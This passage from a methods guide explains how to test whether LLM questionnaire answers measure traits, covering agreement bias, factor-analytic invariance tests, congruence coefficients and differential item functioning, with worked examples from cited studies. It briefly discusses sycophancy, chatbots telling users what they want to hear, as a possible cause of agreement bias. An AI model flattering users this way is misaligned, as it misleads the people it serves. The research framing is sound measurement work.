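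The bias share can also be high when bias is small, if the trait itself varies little. If people have a standard deviation of 0.6 in the trait and 0.2 in bias, the bias share is 0.04/0.40 = 10%. If a group of models has the same spread of bias but a standard deviation of only 0.1 in the trait, the share is 0.04/0.05 = 80%. Models may have such a narrow spread of traits because developers train their assistants toward similar manners. This matters most for the proprietary models, whose bias on two of the five traits was no larger than a typical person's.

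Most models' estimated trait levels were close to the midpoint on every trait, which does not show whether their answers depended on what the items say. A model that answers 4 to everything gets an estimate of exactly 3, but so does a model whose answers depend on what each item says and describe an average personality. A better test would estimate each model's trait level from two separate sets of items, each with balanced keying, and check whether the models keep the same order. For a single model, the test would check whether each estimate differs from the midpoint by more than its standard error.

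There is evidence from outside questionnaires that models have stable differences besides response bias. In *Machine individuality*, Kriegmair and Wulff (2026) had ten open-weight models rate more than 100,000 words on 14 qualities, such as how arousing or how moral they are. They split the variation in the 74.9 million ratings into agreement among models, each model's general lean toward high or low ratings, its reactions to particular words, and noise. Reactions to particular words accounted for 16.9% of the variance on average, ranging from 4.8% for pleasantness to 34% for gender associations. A model's reactions on one quality were also easier to predict from its own reactions on the other 13 than from those of other models. However, the models were rating words rather than describing themselves, and Kriegmair and Wulff leave open whether these differences affect behaviour.

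The data from Meyer and colleagues support the conclusion that a difference between two models' scores on these questionnaires is weak evidence of a difference in the trait, especially if most items are forward-keyed. Meyer and colleagues warn against the broader conclusion that LLMs have no dispositions.

### Misread items, sycophancy and social desirability

A model might also agree with opposite statements because it misunderstands one of them. If it read every reverse-keyed item as its opposite, both F and R would equal θ, and the formulas would count the whole trait as bias. Meyer and colleagues therefore repeated the IPIP-NEO-300 analysis without the reverse-keyed items that contain a negation. The correlations changed by −0.03 to +0.08, so misread negations are not the main cause.

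That leaves reversed items without a negation, such as "I keep my cool", which a model could still misread. But Meyer and colleagues found that a model's bias tended to keep its direction and size within a questionnaire. This fits a general lean toward agreeing or disagreeing better than it fits misreading, which would give a model that presents itself as kind and calm a positive bias on agreeableness and a negative one on neuroticism.

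Misreading does seem important in some other models. In *Probable but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) tested 14 decision models, which return a probability for each point of a rating scale instead of text. The models answered a Lithuanian workplace survey as 100 real employees who had taken it. For half of the models, most or nearly all of the extra agreement came from reverse-keyed items. The most extreme case was Microsoft-Decision-1, which averaged 3.86 on "I usually resist new ideas", where people averaged 1.86. Its answers to forward-keyed items were slightly lower than people's. These averages don't prove that it misread the items, because a lower trait level combined with a bias toward agreeing would produce the same pattern. Examining individual items, as Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė did, helps to distinguish these explanations.

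Sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to tell users what they want to hear, is another possible explanation. Sühr and colleagues had found that three earlier models leaned toward agreement. Meyer and colleagues reject sycophancy because some models in their panel leaned toward agreement and others toward disagreement. This rules out a push toward "yes" shared by all the models, but the bias could still have different causes in different models. One developer's training might encourage agreement, while another's might make the model reluctant to endorse statements about itself.

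The bias may be towards a particular word rather than towards agreement. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) asked five models questions about legal texts, first with two neutral options and then as yes/no questions. In English, the models chose "no" 31% to 203% more often than they had chosen the corresponding neutral option. When he asked "Do you disagree", so that "no" meant agreement, four of the five still favoured "no". He found no consistent pattern in German or Polish. The results show how a preference for a word can look like an opinion, although the newest of the models dates from January 2025 and the questions had nothing to do with personality.

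Social desirability, by contrast, moves answers in opposite directions on positively and negatively keyed items. A model trained to make a good impression will agree that it cares about others and disagree that it is indifferent to them, so the formulas count the effect as trait. Meyer and colleagues are therefore right that social desirability cannot explain the bias they measured, but a b̂ near zero also does not show that a score is free of social desirability. In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (2024), GPT-4's scores became more flattering when it received 20 questions in one prompt instead of one. With only positively keyed items, the average shift was still 0.76 points, or 1.15 human standard deviations. Balanced keying does not remove this effect, and *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (2026) tries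 a forced-choice format with statements matched for desirability instead.

The half-sum can also contain content that both kinds of item share. "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool" both attribute an emotional life to the respondent, so a model that denies having one may reject both and appear to have a negative bias. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* gives some support for this. It found that one component explained 47.1% of the differences between the models' questionnaire scores, and that models high on it tended to agree more with items about inner life and less with socially desirable ones. However, these two properties and four others together explained only 22.1% of the variation in how strongly items were related to the component. Reluctance to claim feelings also cannot explain why a model would prefer the option labelled B in a lottery.

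### Results from newer models

Newer studies suggest that the bias is often small when models answer as someone else. In *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė gave the same Lithuanian survey to 37 text-generating models, using descriptions of real employees as personas. For all 31 models they tested repeatedly, the correlation between forward- and reverse-keyed items was negative, as it is in people.

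This is compatible with the positive correlations between models. If a model plays 100 employees with the same tendency to agree, that tendency is a constant and does not affect the correlation. The half-sum still detects it, and Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė calculated an equivalent index. On average, the models agreed more than people did by 0.24 of a human standard deviation. The difference ranged from −0.54 for Claude Sonnet 5 to +1.26 for Nova 2 Lite. The models saw all 68 items in a single prompt, which may have made it easier to answer consistently than in the fresh contexts that Meyer and colleagues used.

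The October follow-up, *Probable but Not Valid*, added 11 newer text-generating models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna. Across all 47 models, the median shift toward agreement was 0.21 standard deviations, and GPT-6 Luna's was 0.53. The median difference between the forward and reverse means was 1.20 points, compared with 2.00 in people. The typical model therefore placed its simulated employees' attitudes 0.6 points from the midpoint, while real employees were 1 point away. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė take this to mean that models distinguish less sharply between the two kinds of item.

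For models without personas, the closest comparison is *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026). Contreras wrote 240 rating items about things that chatbots do, such as adding disclaimers or refusing requests, and about half were reverse-keyed. Factor analysis of the answers from 25 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, left 100 items in five scales. All five had alphas of at least 0.93, and the gap between forward- and reverse-keyed items within a scale was at most 0.22. These results look much better than those for the IPIP-NEO-300, but the analysis kept only items that fitted the factors well, which may have removed many of the items most affected by bias. The boldness and verbosity scales also have so few reverse-keyed items that their alphas could still reflect bias.

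Contreras also compared the scores with 151 people's ratings of the models' responses to ordinary requests. The average correlation was 0.09. Only verbosity had a moderate correlation, 0.40, and even its confidence interval included zero.

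## Testing the factor structure step by step

Cronbach's alpha reduces a scale to one number, so it can't distinguish a trait from a shared habit of agreeing. Confirmatory factor analysis (CFA) uses the correlations between all pairs of items instead. The analyst states in advance which items measure which trait, fits that model and checks how closely it reproduces the data. Multi-group CFA does this in two or more conditions at once. The analyst then forces the loadings, intercepts and residual variances to be equal across the conditions, one set at a time, and checks how much worse the model fits.

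### The four models

In any one condition, let κ (kappa) be the mean of the trait, ψ its variance and σᵢ² the residual variance of item i. The one-factor model then predicts

mean of item i = τᵢ + λᵢκ

variance of item i = λᵢ²ψ + σᵢ²

The covariance of two items is λᵢλⱼψ, as before. The software searches for the parameter values that bring the predicted means, variances and covariances closest to the observed ones. Each model in the sequence keeps the previous model's restrictions and adds another set.

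| Model | What must be equal in both conditions | What the analyst may then compare | New restrictions for ten items and two conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items load on which trait | Only the general pattern | None |
| Metric | Also the loadings | The trait's spread and its relations with other variables | 9 |
| Scalar | Also the intercepts | Average trait levels | 9 |
| Strict | Also the residual variances | Single raw scores, including how much they scatter | 10 |

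Equal loadings mean that one unit of extraversion moves each item by the same number of points under both prompts. A researcher can then compare how well extraversion predicts, say, the length of a model's replies under each prompt. Average extraversion scores are still not comparable, because the new prompt might have made some items easier to agree with.

The scalar step tests for that. When the intercepts are equal, the difference between an item's two means must be its loading times the difference in the trait, so a single trait difference has to account for all the items. In the earlier example of a ten-item scale, every loading is 0.5 and rewording raises five of the intercepts by 0.5. The scalar model fits best with a trait increase of 0.5, which predicts a rise of 0.25 on every item. The actual rises are 0.5 on five items and zero on the others, so the scalar model fits badly. The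 metric model still fits well, because the rewording did not affect the covariances.

Strict invariance also requires the amount of noise in the answers to each item to be equal across conditions. Vaguer instructions, for instance, might violate this by making individual answers more erratic, even if the expected answers stay the same. Equal noise matters when individual scores are used, as in Meredith's hiring example.

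If a step fails, every later model includes the restriction that failed, so the analyst should either stop there or lift the restriction for the few items responsible, which gives partial invariance.

### Setting the unit and the zero point

The analyst has to choose the trait's unit and zero point before the software can estimate the model's parameters. In the configural model, one option is to set the trait's mean to 0 and its variance to 1 in both conditions. Each condition then has its own scale, so this does not assume that the conditions have the same trait level.

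The later steps put the two conditions on the same scale. Equal loadings give the trait the same unit in conditions A and B, so the software can estimate the trait variance in B. Equal intercepts give it the same zero point, so the software can also estimate the trait mean in B, which is the difference most researchers want to measure. Because each of these steps frees one parameter, ten equalities add only nine restrictions.

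Many programs instead fix the loading of one marker item at 1 in every condition, which distorts the other loadings if the marker's loading has changed. Suppose all ten loadings are 0.5 under prompt A, and prompt B halves the marker's loading to 0.25. Relative to the marker, the other nine loadings appear to double from 1 to 2, although they haven't changed. It is therefore worth repeating the analysis with a different marker.

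Groups can still be compared when some items work differently across them, provided that other items work the same way and can link the scales. Reise, Widaman and Pugh (1993) made this point in *Confirmatory Factor Analysis and Item Response Theory*, using mood ratings from Minnesota and China.

### Answers on a five-point scale

The linear model treats a rating as if it could take any value, but a model choosing between five options can only answer 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5. A version for ordered answers assumes a continuous tendency to agree behind each rating:

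x* = λη + ε

Four thresholds divide this tendency into the five options. For instance, the respondent answers 4 when x* lies between the third and fourth thresholds. The scalar step then requires equal thresholds instead of equal intercepts. *Measurement invariance across age, gender, ethnicity, and psychopathology*, a study of a children's questionnaire, follows this approach, constraining loadings, thresholds and residual variances in turn.

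Suppose an item has a loading of 0.6, a residual standard deviation of 0.8 and a third threshold of 0.5. A respondent one unit above average on the trait then has a 55% chance of answering 4 or 5. If a new prompt relabels option 4 from "agree" to "somewhat agree" and this lowers the threshold to 0.1, the same respondent's chance rises to 73%.

The tendency x* has no unit either. Analysts usually start by fixing its residual variance at 1 in both conditions, and let it vary in the second condition only after setting loadings and thresholds equal across the two.

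LLMs often use only part of the scale. In their August 2026 audit of 37 models, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė found that a simulated employee's ratings had a standard deviation of 0.79 on average, compared with 1.19 for real employees. If no respondent ever answers 1 under prompt B, the software can't estimate the first threshold for that prompt. The analyst can merge options 1 and 2, but has to do so in both conditions. Averaging each respondent's answer over 20 or more runs avoids the problem, since the averages are nearly continuous and suit the linear model.

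### When the same respondents answer twice

If the same 200 personas answer under both prompts, the analyst needs the repeated-measures version, which puts both sets of answers into one model. Ten items become 20 variables, and extraversion becomes two correlated traits, one for each prompt. The sequence of equalities stays the same. The new element is a correlation between the residuals of each item and its counterpart:

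cov(xᵢA, xᵢB) = λᵢAλᵢBψAB + cᵢ

Here ψAB is the covariance between the trait under prompt A and the trait under prompt B, and cᵢ is any covariance between the two answers to item i that the trait does not explain. The model omits cᵢ for answers to two different items.

If the item about parties has a loading of 0.6 under both prompts, and the two traits have variances of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, the shared trait accounts for a covariance of 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.9 ≈ 0.32. If party-loving characters raise the observed covariance to 0.50, the remaining 0.18 is cᵢ. Without this term, the model would fit poorly even if measurement were perfectly invariant across the prompts, and it would probably overestimate the correlation between the two traits.

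The drawback is a larger model. A 60-item questionnaire becomes 120 variables, so the covariance matrix would be singular even with 120 personas. Testing the 12 BFI-2 items for one trait at a time requires only 24 variables.

### Judging how much worse the fit has become

The traditional test uses χ² (chi-squared), which is roughly the number of respondents multiplied by the remaining discrepancy between model and data. Each step adds restrictions, which raises χ², and the analyst checks whether the rise is larger than chance would produce for that number of restrictions. Because χ² grows with the number of respondents, and researchers can generate thousands of personas cheaply, they could reject invariance over differences too small to matter.

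Three other indices depend less on sample size. The comparative fit index (CFI) measures how much better the model is than a baseline in which no items correlate:

CFI = 1 − (χ² − df) / (χ²₀ − df₀)

The degrees of freedom (df) are the number of observed means, variances and covariances minus the number of estimated parameters, and the subscript 0 marks the baseline. A CFI of 1 is the best possible. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) is the misfit per degree of freedom, for G conditions and N respondents in total:

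RMSEA = √(G(χ² − df) / (df × N))

The standardised root mean square residual (SRMR) is the typical gap between observed and predicted correlations. Lower values are better for both the RMSEA and the SRMR. The usual limits for a single model, from Hu and Bentler's 1999 simulations, are a CFI of at least 0.95, an RMSEA of at most 0.06 and an SRMR of at most 0.08. Many researchers also accept a CFI of 0.90 and an RMSEA of 0.08.

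Invariance tests use the change in these indices from one step to the next. In 2002, Cheung and Rensvold tested 20 indices in a two-group simulation and recommended the change in CFI, along with two less common measures, because it depended on neither sample size nor model complexity. Their limit is a drop in CFI of 0.01. Fang Fang Chen proposed further limits in 2007. RMSEA may rise by up to 0.015 at any step, and SRMR by up to 0.030 at the metric step and 0.015 at the scalar and strict steps. *Determinants of higher education teachers’ intention to use technology-based exams* applies Chen's limits to a survey.

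Methodologists disagree about these limits. Meade, Johnson and Braddy, in *Power and sensitivity of alternative fit indices in tests of measurement invariance*, simulated data that were not invariant and found that a CFI limit of 0.002, five times stricter than Cheung and Rensvold's, generally worked well. Groskurth, Bluemke and Lechner (2023), in *Why we need to abandon fixed cutoffs for goodness-of-fit indices*, object to any universal limit, because a limit is only valid for data similar to the simulations behind it. *Construct validation of HER-WELL*, a study of a wellness questionnaire, notes that fixed limits are especially unreliable for models of ordered answers.

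This objection is especially strong for LLMs, because the classic simulations did not include respondents who share a biography or items that nearly every respondent answers with a 4. An analyst can instead derive a limit for the data at hand. For the scalar step, the analyst simulates perhaps 1,000 datasets with the same number of respondents, the estimated loadings and equal intercepts, and records how far CFI drops by chance. The analyst then simulates a second batch with the smallest difference that would matter, such as a shift of 0.25 in three of ten intercepts. *The simulation-cum-ROC approach* uses this kind of comparison to find the limit that best balances false alarms against missed differences. If the CFI drops in the two batches overlap heavily, the study has too few respondents to answer the question.

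### A worked case: simulated men and women

Cipriani, Okopnyi and colleagues (2025), in *In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales*, provide a complete sequence of tests for LLM data. They asked a July 2024 version of GPT-4o-mini to impersonate British people and fill in questionnaires. In the second of their four studies, each prompt gave the person's age and gender. The questionnaire had 25 items about confidence with information technology, grouped into six factors, and the simulated sample contained 153 men and 178 women.

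| Model | df | χ² | CFI | Change in CFI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Configural | 520 | 1114.49 | 0.954 | |
| Metric | 539 | 1151.36 | 0.953 | −0.001 |
| Scalar | 558 | 1423.97 | 0.932 | −0.021 |
| Strict | 583 | 1455.27 | 0.931 | −0.001 |

Each step's restrictions add degrees of freedom. With 25 items and six factors, the metric and scalar steps each add 25 − 6 = 19, and the strict step adds 25.

The loadings easily meet the criteria for invariance, but the scalar step lowers CFI by more than twice the usual limit of 0.01. χ² rises by 273 for 19 new restrictions, compared with 37 at the metric step. The χ² values imply RMSEAs of about 0.083, 0.083, 0.097 and 0.095, so RMSEA rises by about 0.014 at the scalar step, just within Chen's limit. But Cipriani and colleagues had decided to require both criteria, so scalar invariance fails by their own rule.

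They describe this result as "limited evidence for scalar invariance" but still count their hypothesis of invariance across gender as supported. In the abstract they go further and report "full internal measurement invariance across gender" for the simulated data. Yet when they compared simulated with real respondents in the same study, they called metric invariance only partially supported because CFI had dropped by 0.016. The good result at the strict step doesn't resolve the scalar problem, since that model still contains the unequal intercepts. A researcher could use these data to compare how the six kinds of confidence relate to each other among simulated men and women, but not to compare the two groups' average confidence, because the gender gap on some items is larger or smaller than differences in the six factors can explain.

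The other three studies had mixed results. On two new scales, about shame and anxiety over AI, the simulated men and women passed every step, with CFI never falling by more than 0.003. On a scale about noticing climate change, CFI was only 0.827 in the configural model and fell to 0.640 at the scalar step. Even the two passes may mean little, because if GPT-4o-mini ignored gender when answering, the simulated men and women would be two samples from the same population and any questionnaire would pass. This is plausible, since Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė found that switching the gender in a persona moved scores by an average of only 0.06 human standard deviations.

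Cipriani and colleagues gave every simulated person three differently worded prompts, but averaged the three answers to each item before the analysis. Keeping the answers separate would have allowed a repeated-measures test of whether the questionnaire worked the same way under all three wordings.

Human questionnaire data often fail the scalar step too, and the consequences can be modest. Yang and Ma (2026), in *Reconsidering Global Comparisons of Scientist Trustworthiness*, reanalysed answers from 69,534 people in 68 countries and regions and found metric but not scalar invariance. For the six items they could adjust, the adjusted and unadjusted rankings correlated at 0.995, although 36 of the 68 places changed position, typically by one rank. A failed scalar test therefore shows that a comparison of averages needs correcting, but not how large the error is.

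### When the first step fails

Sühr and colleagues considered a multi-group test on people and LLMs, but the factor model fit the LLM answers too poorly for them to begin. They presented the peer-reviewed version of their paper at an ACM conference in November 2025. The models they tested, Llama 2 and the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, were already old by then.

They first gave the models the IPIP Big Five Markers without personas and calculated "agree bias", the average of the forward-keyed answers minus the average of the reverse-keyed answers after flipping, or F − (6 − R). This is exactly twice Meyer and colleagues' bias estimate b̂. Agree bias was 0.6 for GPT-4 and about 1.5 for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, so b̂ was about 0.3 for GPT-4 and 0.75 for the other two. The average agree bias among 1,015,342 people was close to zero. GPT-4's was larger than that of 89% of people, which is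 high but not extraordinary. The other two models were so far outside the human range that chance is an unlikely explanation (p < 0.005).

The factor analysis used the BFI-2 with 100 personas, each consisting of a few short statements such as "I love to hike". In human data, the items for each trait form a separate block, and forward- and reverse-keyed items load in opposite directions. None of the three models produced these blocks, and only GPT-4 showed some separation between forward- and reverse-keyed items. The table gives the results for items asked in fresh contexts.

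| Respondents | Alpha | CFI, one factor per trait | CFI, three subscales per trait | CFI, all five traits together | RMSEA, all five traits together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.85 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| GPT-4 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.12 |
| People | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.07 |

*The first three columns of figures are averages over the five traits. The human figures for all five traits together come from the IPIP Big Five Markers.*

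All the alphas are at or above the customary 0.70, and GPT-4's is higher than the human one. Sühr and colleagues argue that these alphas can't be read as reliability, because the calculation assumes a factor model that does not fit. They did not continue to the metric step because the unrestricted model had already failed, and making the loadings equal across groups can only worsen the fit.

The size of the gap between people and LLMs is harder to judge. The human answers also miss the 0.95 limit in every column, mainly because simple models are hard to fit to long personality questionnaires. The five-trait model has 1,700 degrees of freedom, and with only 100 respondents χ² tends to be too high even for a correct model, which lowers CFI. GPT-4's CFI also falls from 0.74 with one factor to 0.50 with three subscales. This is odd, because a model with three freely correlated subscales includes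 the one-factor model as a special case and should fit at least as well. Perhaps the subscales were not free to correlate, or the estimation ran into problems. These doubts matter most for GPT-4, whose one-factor fit was close to the human level. Llama 2 fits so badly that sample size is unlikely to be the explanation.

Sühr and colleagues conclude that the BFI-2 is not measurement invariant between people and these LLMs. Their evidence supports this at the configural level, at least for Llama 2 and GPT-3.5.

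### Sampled answers without a human structure

Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg had similar difficulties without personas in *Cognitive Phantoms in LLMs Through the Lens of Latent Variables* (2024; journal version May 2025). They collected 401 sets of answers from each of three GPT models, now also outdated, and varied the temperature between 0 and 1 so that the answers would differ. The models and a sample of 365 people in the UK answered both the HEXACO-60, which measures six traits, including honesty-humility, and a 42-item questionnaire about dark traits such as sadistic cruelty.

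GPT-4 Turbo always gave the same answer to some items, which ruled out a factor analysis. The dark-trait answers of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 had too little shared variation to be factor analyzed. On the HEXACO-60, the factor model for GPT-3.5 Turbo produced impossible correlations above 1 between traits, and the one for GPT-4 did not converge. The factor model fitted people's answers only moderately, with a CFI of 0.75, but an exploratory analysis, which lets the data determine the factors, still grouped most of their items sensibly. For both GPT models, the first exploratory factor consisted almost entirely of reverse-keyed items, which suggests that the direction of the wording influenced the answers more than the trait did.

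The average scores did not reveal these problems. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored higher than people on sadistic cruelty, which might alarm a safety researcher, but its scores probably don't measure either cruelty or honesty-humility, because the two rose together. Its honesty-humility scores correlated positively with its scores on all four dark traits (0.40 to 0.41), while among people these correlations were negative (−0.33 to −0.57).

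Peereboom and colleagues suggest that human-like traits may not exist in LLMs. Their data cannot establish this, because all of each model's answers came from the same prompt, and factor analysis cannot detect a trait that does not vary. They acknowledge that their method depends on treating an LLM as a population.

Newer work has run into the same problem. *The Artificial Personality Model* (2026) could not identify any confirmatory model for the BFI-2-S, a short form of the BFI-2, with conversational agents, and it also found low reliability. Contreras cites a 2025 study by Wang and colleagues that also failed to recover the Big Five from LLM answers. Failure to identify a model or get it to converge is weaker evidence against a factor structure than poor fit in a converged model, because a small sample or items with almost no variation can cause such a failure even when the structure is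 right.

### High similarity by chance

Researchers who cannot fit a confirmatory model sometimes run an exploratory analysis in each group and compare the loadings. The usual measure is Tucker's congruence coefficient:

φ = Σ aᵢbᵢ / √(Σ aᵢ² × Σ bᵢ²)

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the loadings of item i in the two groups. Identical patterns give a φ (phi) of 1, and by a common rule of thumb, 0.85 means fair similarity and 0.95 means the patterns are practically equal.

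Unlike an ordinary correlation, φ does not subtract the average loading from each set first, so it is high whenever all the loadings are positive and of similar size. Suppose four items have loadings of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 in people and 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 in an LLM. The order is reversed and the ordinary correlation is −1, but φ is 1.64/1.74 = 0.94.

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė measured how much similarity arises this way. For each model and questionnaire, they extracted three factors, matched them to the human factors and calculated φ. They then shuffled the item labels 500 times, recalculating φ each time, to see what values it takes when the loadings belong to the wrong items.

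| Questionnaire | Average φ | Average φ after shuffling | Models above chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work engagement | 0.859 | 0.764 | 27 of 37 |
| Work performance | 0.828 | 0.365 | 30 of 30 |
| Engagement with change | 0.802 | 0.708 | 20 of 37 |
| Attitudes to change | 0.770 | 0.730 | 16 of 37 |

*For work performance, seven models without a valid factor solution are left out. The two questionnaires about change count two such models each as not above chance.*

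The work engagement scale has the highest φ, but ten of the 37 models did no better than chance on it. One of them, Nemotron 3 Super, had a φ of 0.856, which would pass the rule of thumb. The slightly lower φ for work performance is much stronger evidence, because shuffled labels gave only 0.365. When nearly all items on a scale rise and fall together, φ has little power to distinguish a matching structure from a different one, so a result within the chance range does not prove that a model's structure differs from the human one.

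This problem tends to be worse in LLM answers because their subscales overlap more. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė found that 67% of subscale pairs in the average model's answers were too closely related to count as separate, compared with 33% in people's. In Cipriani and colleagues' technology study, simulated confidence in communicating online correlated at 0.30 with real people's confidence in the same skill, but at 0.35 with their confidence in solving problems. The six-factor model still fitted the simulated answers well, so good configural fit does not guarantee that an LLM's answers distinguish the traits.

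Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė had also planned to check the change in CFI, but dropped this check because the confirmatory models did not converge reliably with 100 simulated employees. Shuffling item labels requires no confirmatory model, so it would also work for comparing the loadings from two prompts. It tests only whether the patterns of loadings resemble each other more than they would by chance, so two prompts could pass and still have different intercepts on every item.

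## Finding the items that behave differently: differential item functioning

When the scalar step fails, some intercepts differ between the two conditions, but the drop in CFI does not show which ones. Methods for differential item functioning (DIF) test each item separately. An item shows DIF if respondents at the same trait level answer it differently in the two conditions. The idea comes from educational testing. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (2018) traces the term to a 1979 paper by Scheuneman, who called an item unbiased if people of the same ability are equally likely to answer it correctly, whatever their group.

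Matching on the trait separates DIF from a change in answers that comes from a change in the trait. If a job-interview prompt makes personas more extraverted, their average answer to "Is talkative" rises. But the item shows no DIF as long as personas with the same level of extraversion give the same answers with and without the prompt. *Differential Item Functioning* (Wallin and Huang, 2026), a review of the methods, uses the field's term "impact" for a difference in the trait itself.

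### Uniform and non-uniform DIF

Most DIF methods work with odds. An event with probability p has odds of p/(1 − p), so a probability of 50% means odds of 1 and a probability of 80% means odds of 4. For an item rated from 1 to 5, a common model is

ln odds(x ≥ r) = aη − κᵣ + δg + γηg

Here r is a rating from 2 to 5, η is the trait, and g is 0 under prompt A and 1 under prompt B. The discrimination a corresponds to the loading, and the thresholds κᵣ (kappa) determine how much of the trait a respondent needs to reach each rating. For respondents at the same trait level, prompt B changes the log odds of a higher answer by δ + γη.

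If γ is zero, the odds change by the same factor at every trait level, and the DIF is uniform. For an item with a condition coefficient δ of 0.8, the odds of a higher answer are about 2.2 times as large under prompt B as under prompt A at the same trait level (e^0.8 ≈ 2.2). A respondent with a 50% chance of answering 4 or 5 under prompt A has a 69% chance under prompt B, and one with a 90% chance under prompt A has a 95% chance under prompt B. The odds ratio is the same in both cases, but the gain in percentage points shrinks when the starting chance is near 0% or 100%.

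If γ is not zero, the DIF is non-uniform. With δ = 0.8 and γ = −0.5, prompt B multiplies the odds of a higher answer by 3.7 for a respondent one unit below average on the trait, but by only 1.3 for a respondent one unit above. Beyond 1.6 units above average, prompt B makes a higher answer less likely. Uniform DIF corresponds to a changed intercept in the factor model, and non-uniform DIF to a changed loading.

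### Mantel–Haenszel: comparing within bands

The oldest of the three main procedures needs little more than counting. The analyst first adds up each respondent's answers to the other items of the scale, leaving out the one under test, and uses this "rest score" to sort respondents into bands. The next step is to reduce the ratings to two categories, for example 4 or 5 ("agree") against 1 to 3. Within each band, the analyst counts how many respondents agree under each prompt, and then combines the bands into one odds ratio:

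OR = Σ(y_B n_A / T) / Σ(y_A n_B / T)

In each band, y is the number who agree, n is the number who do not, the subscript marks the prompt, and T is the total. The constructed example below has 60 personas under prompt A and 60 different ones under prompt B.

| Extraversion on the other items | Agree under A | Agree under B | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 4 of 20 | 7 of 20 | 2.2 |
| Middle | 10 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 2.3 |
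| High | 15 of 20 | 17 of 20 | 1.9 |

The combined odds ratio is 2.1, close to the 2.2 of the item above. The χ² statistic, with one degree of freedom and no continuity correction, is 3.3 (p ≈ 0.07). So even a difference this large can fail to reach statistical significance with 60 personas per prompt.

Mantel–Haenszel suits small samples because it estimates only one number per item and assumes no particular curve. But dividing a small sample into bands quickly leaves too few respondents in each, and a band in which everyone gives the same answer contributes nothing to the estimate. The method can also miss non-uniform DIF, because an odds ratio above 1 in the low band and one below 1 in the high band can cancel out.

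Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, used the procedure with language models as respondents. They compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models on HarmBench, a benchmark of 398 usable prompts that tests whether models refuse harmful requests. With so few models, they used only three bands. Thirteen prompts showed DIF between the developers. But when they matched models on their refusals of the same type of request (direct requests, requests embedded in a longer scenario, or requests for copyrighted text), only one prompt showed DIF.

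An item can therefore show DIF because the analyst matched respondents on too broad a quantity. This could also happen with a Big Five trait such as extraversion. If a prompt makes personas more assertive but no more sociable, the assertiveness items may show DIF when the analyst matches on overall extraversion. But the narrower score is not necessarily the right one because, as Stewart and colleagues point out, it uses the same items as the test and can absorb real differences between developers.

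### Ordinal logistic regression

Regression avoids both the bands and the reduction to two categories. The analyst fits three models to the ratings of one item:

1. The answer depends on the trait estimate alone.
2. The answer depends on the trait estimate and the condition.
3. The answer depends on the trait estimate, the condition and their product.

A clear improvement in fit from model 1 to model 2 indicates uniform DIF, and one from model 2 to model 3 indicates non-uniform DIF. The analyst measures improvement as twice the rise in log-likelihood and compares it with a χ² distribution. *The equivalence of measures on the Connectedness to Nature Scale* gives a human example, comparing Spanish and American respondents. For item 6, adding the country improved the fit by 49.3 with one extra parameter, which indicates strong uniform DIF. Adding the product improved it by only 0.5, so the item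 shows no sign of non-uniform DIF.

The usual version assumes proportional odds, which means the condition has the same coefficient for the odds of answering at least 2 as for the odds of answering at least 5. In the nature study, only three items met this assumption, and the rest needed a model with more parameters.

Regression helps when there are few respondents because it uses everyone's exact score. A five-point item needs at most seven parameters: four thresholds and three coefficients. Estimation can still fail if, say, every respondent under prompt B answers 5, because the best-fitting coefficient is then infinite. A ridge penalty prevents this by pulling coefficients toward zero. Stewart and colleagues checked their first result with a regression that used this penalty, and it flagged 17 prompts instead of 13.

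Both methods can also show false DIF when the trait itself differs between conditions, as it should when the persona changes. A rest score contains noise, so respondents with equal scores can still differ in the trait. If a prompt raises the trait by one standard deviation and the rest score has a reliability of 0.8, respondents matched on that score still differ by about 0.2 standard deviations. An item with a discrimination of 1.5 would then appear to have DIF of about 0.3 in log odds, although it works identically under both prompts.

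### The likelihood-ratio test under the graded response model

The third procedure treats the trait as latent, so it accounts for this noise. The graded response model is the formula above without the two condition terms, fitted to all the items together. The analyst proceeds as follows:

1. Fit the model to both conditions with the parameters of every item equal across them, but let the trait's mean and variance differ.
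2. Fit it again with the parameters of the studied item free to differ.
3. Double the difference in log-likelihood and compare it with a χ² distribution. A five-point item has one discrimination and four thresholds, so there are five degrees of freedom, and the 5% limit is 11.1.
4. If the result is significant, free only the thresholds to see whether that explains the difference or whether the discrimination has changed too.

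This test uses a small sample efficiently because it draws on every answer to every item and does not treat a noisy score as the trait itself. However, it also needs the most data. A ten-item scale already has 50 item parameters, so a few hundred respondents per condition is a sensible minimum, and rarely used ratings cause the same problems as in factor analysis. Prior distributions can make the estimates more stable. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* used weakly informative priors to fit a graded response model to the Big Five answers of LLMs with personas, though it did so to estimate trait levels.

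In their standard form, all three procedures assume different respondents in the two conditions. If the same personas answer under both prompts, the regression needs standard errors that allow for the pairing, and the graded response model needs two correlated traits, as in the repeated-measures factor model.

### How large, and how many by chance

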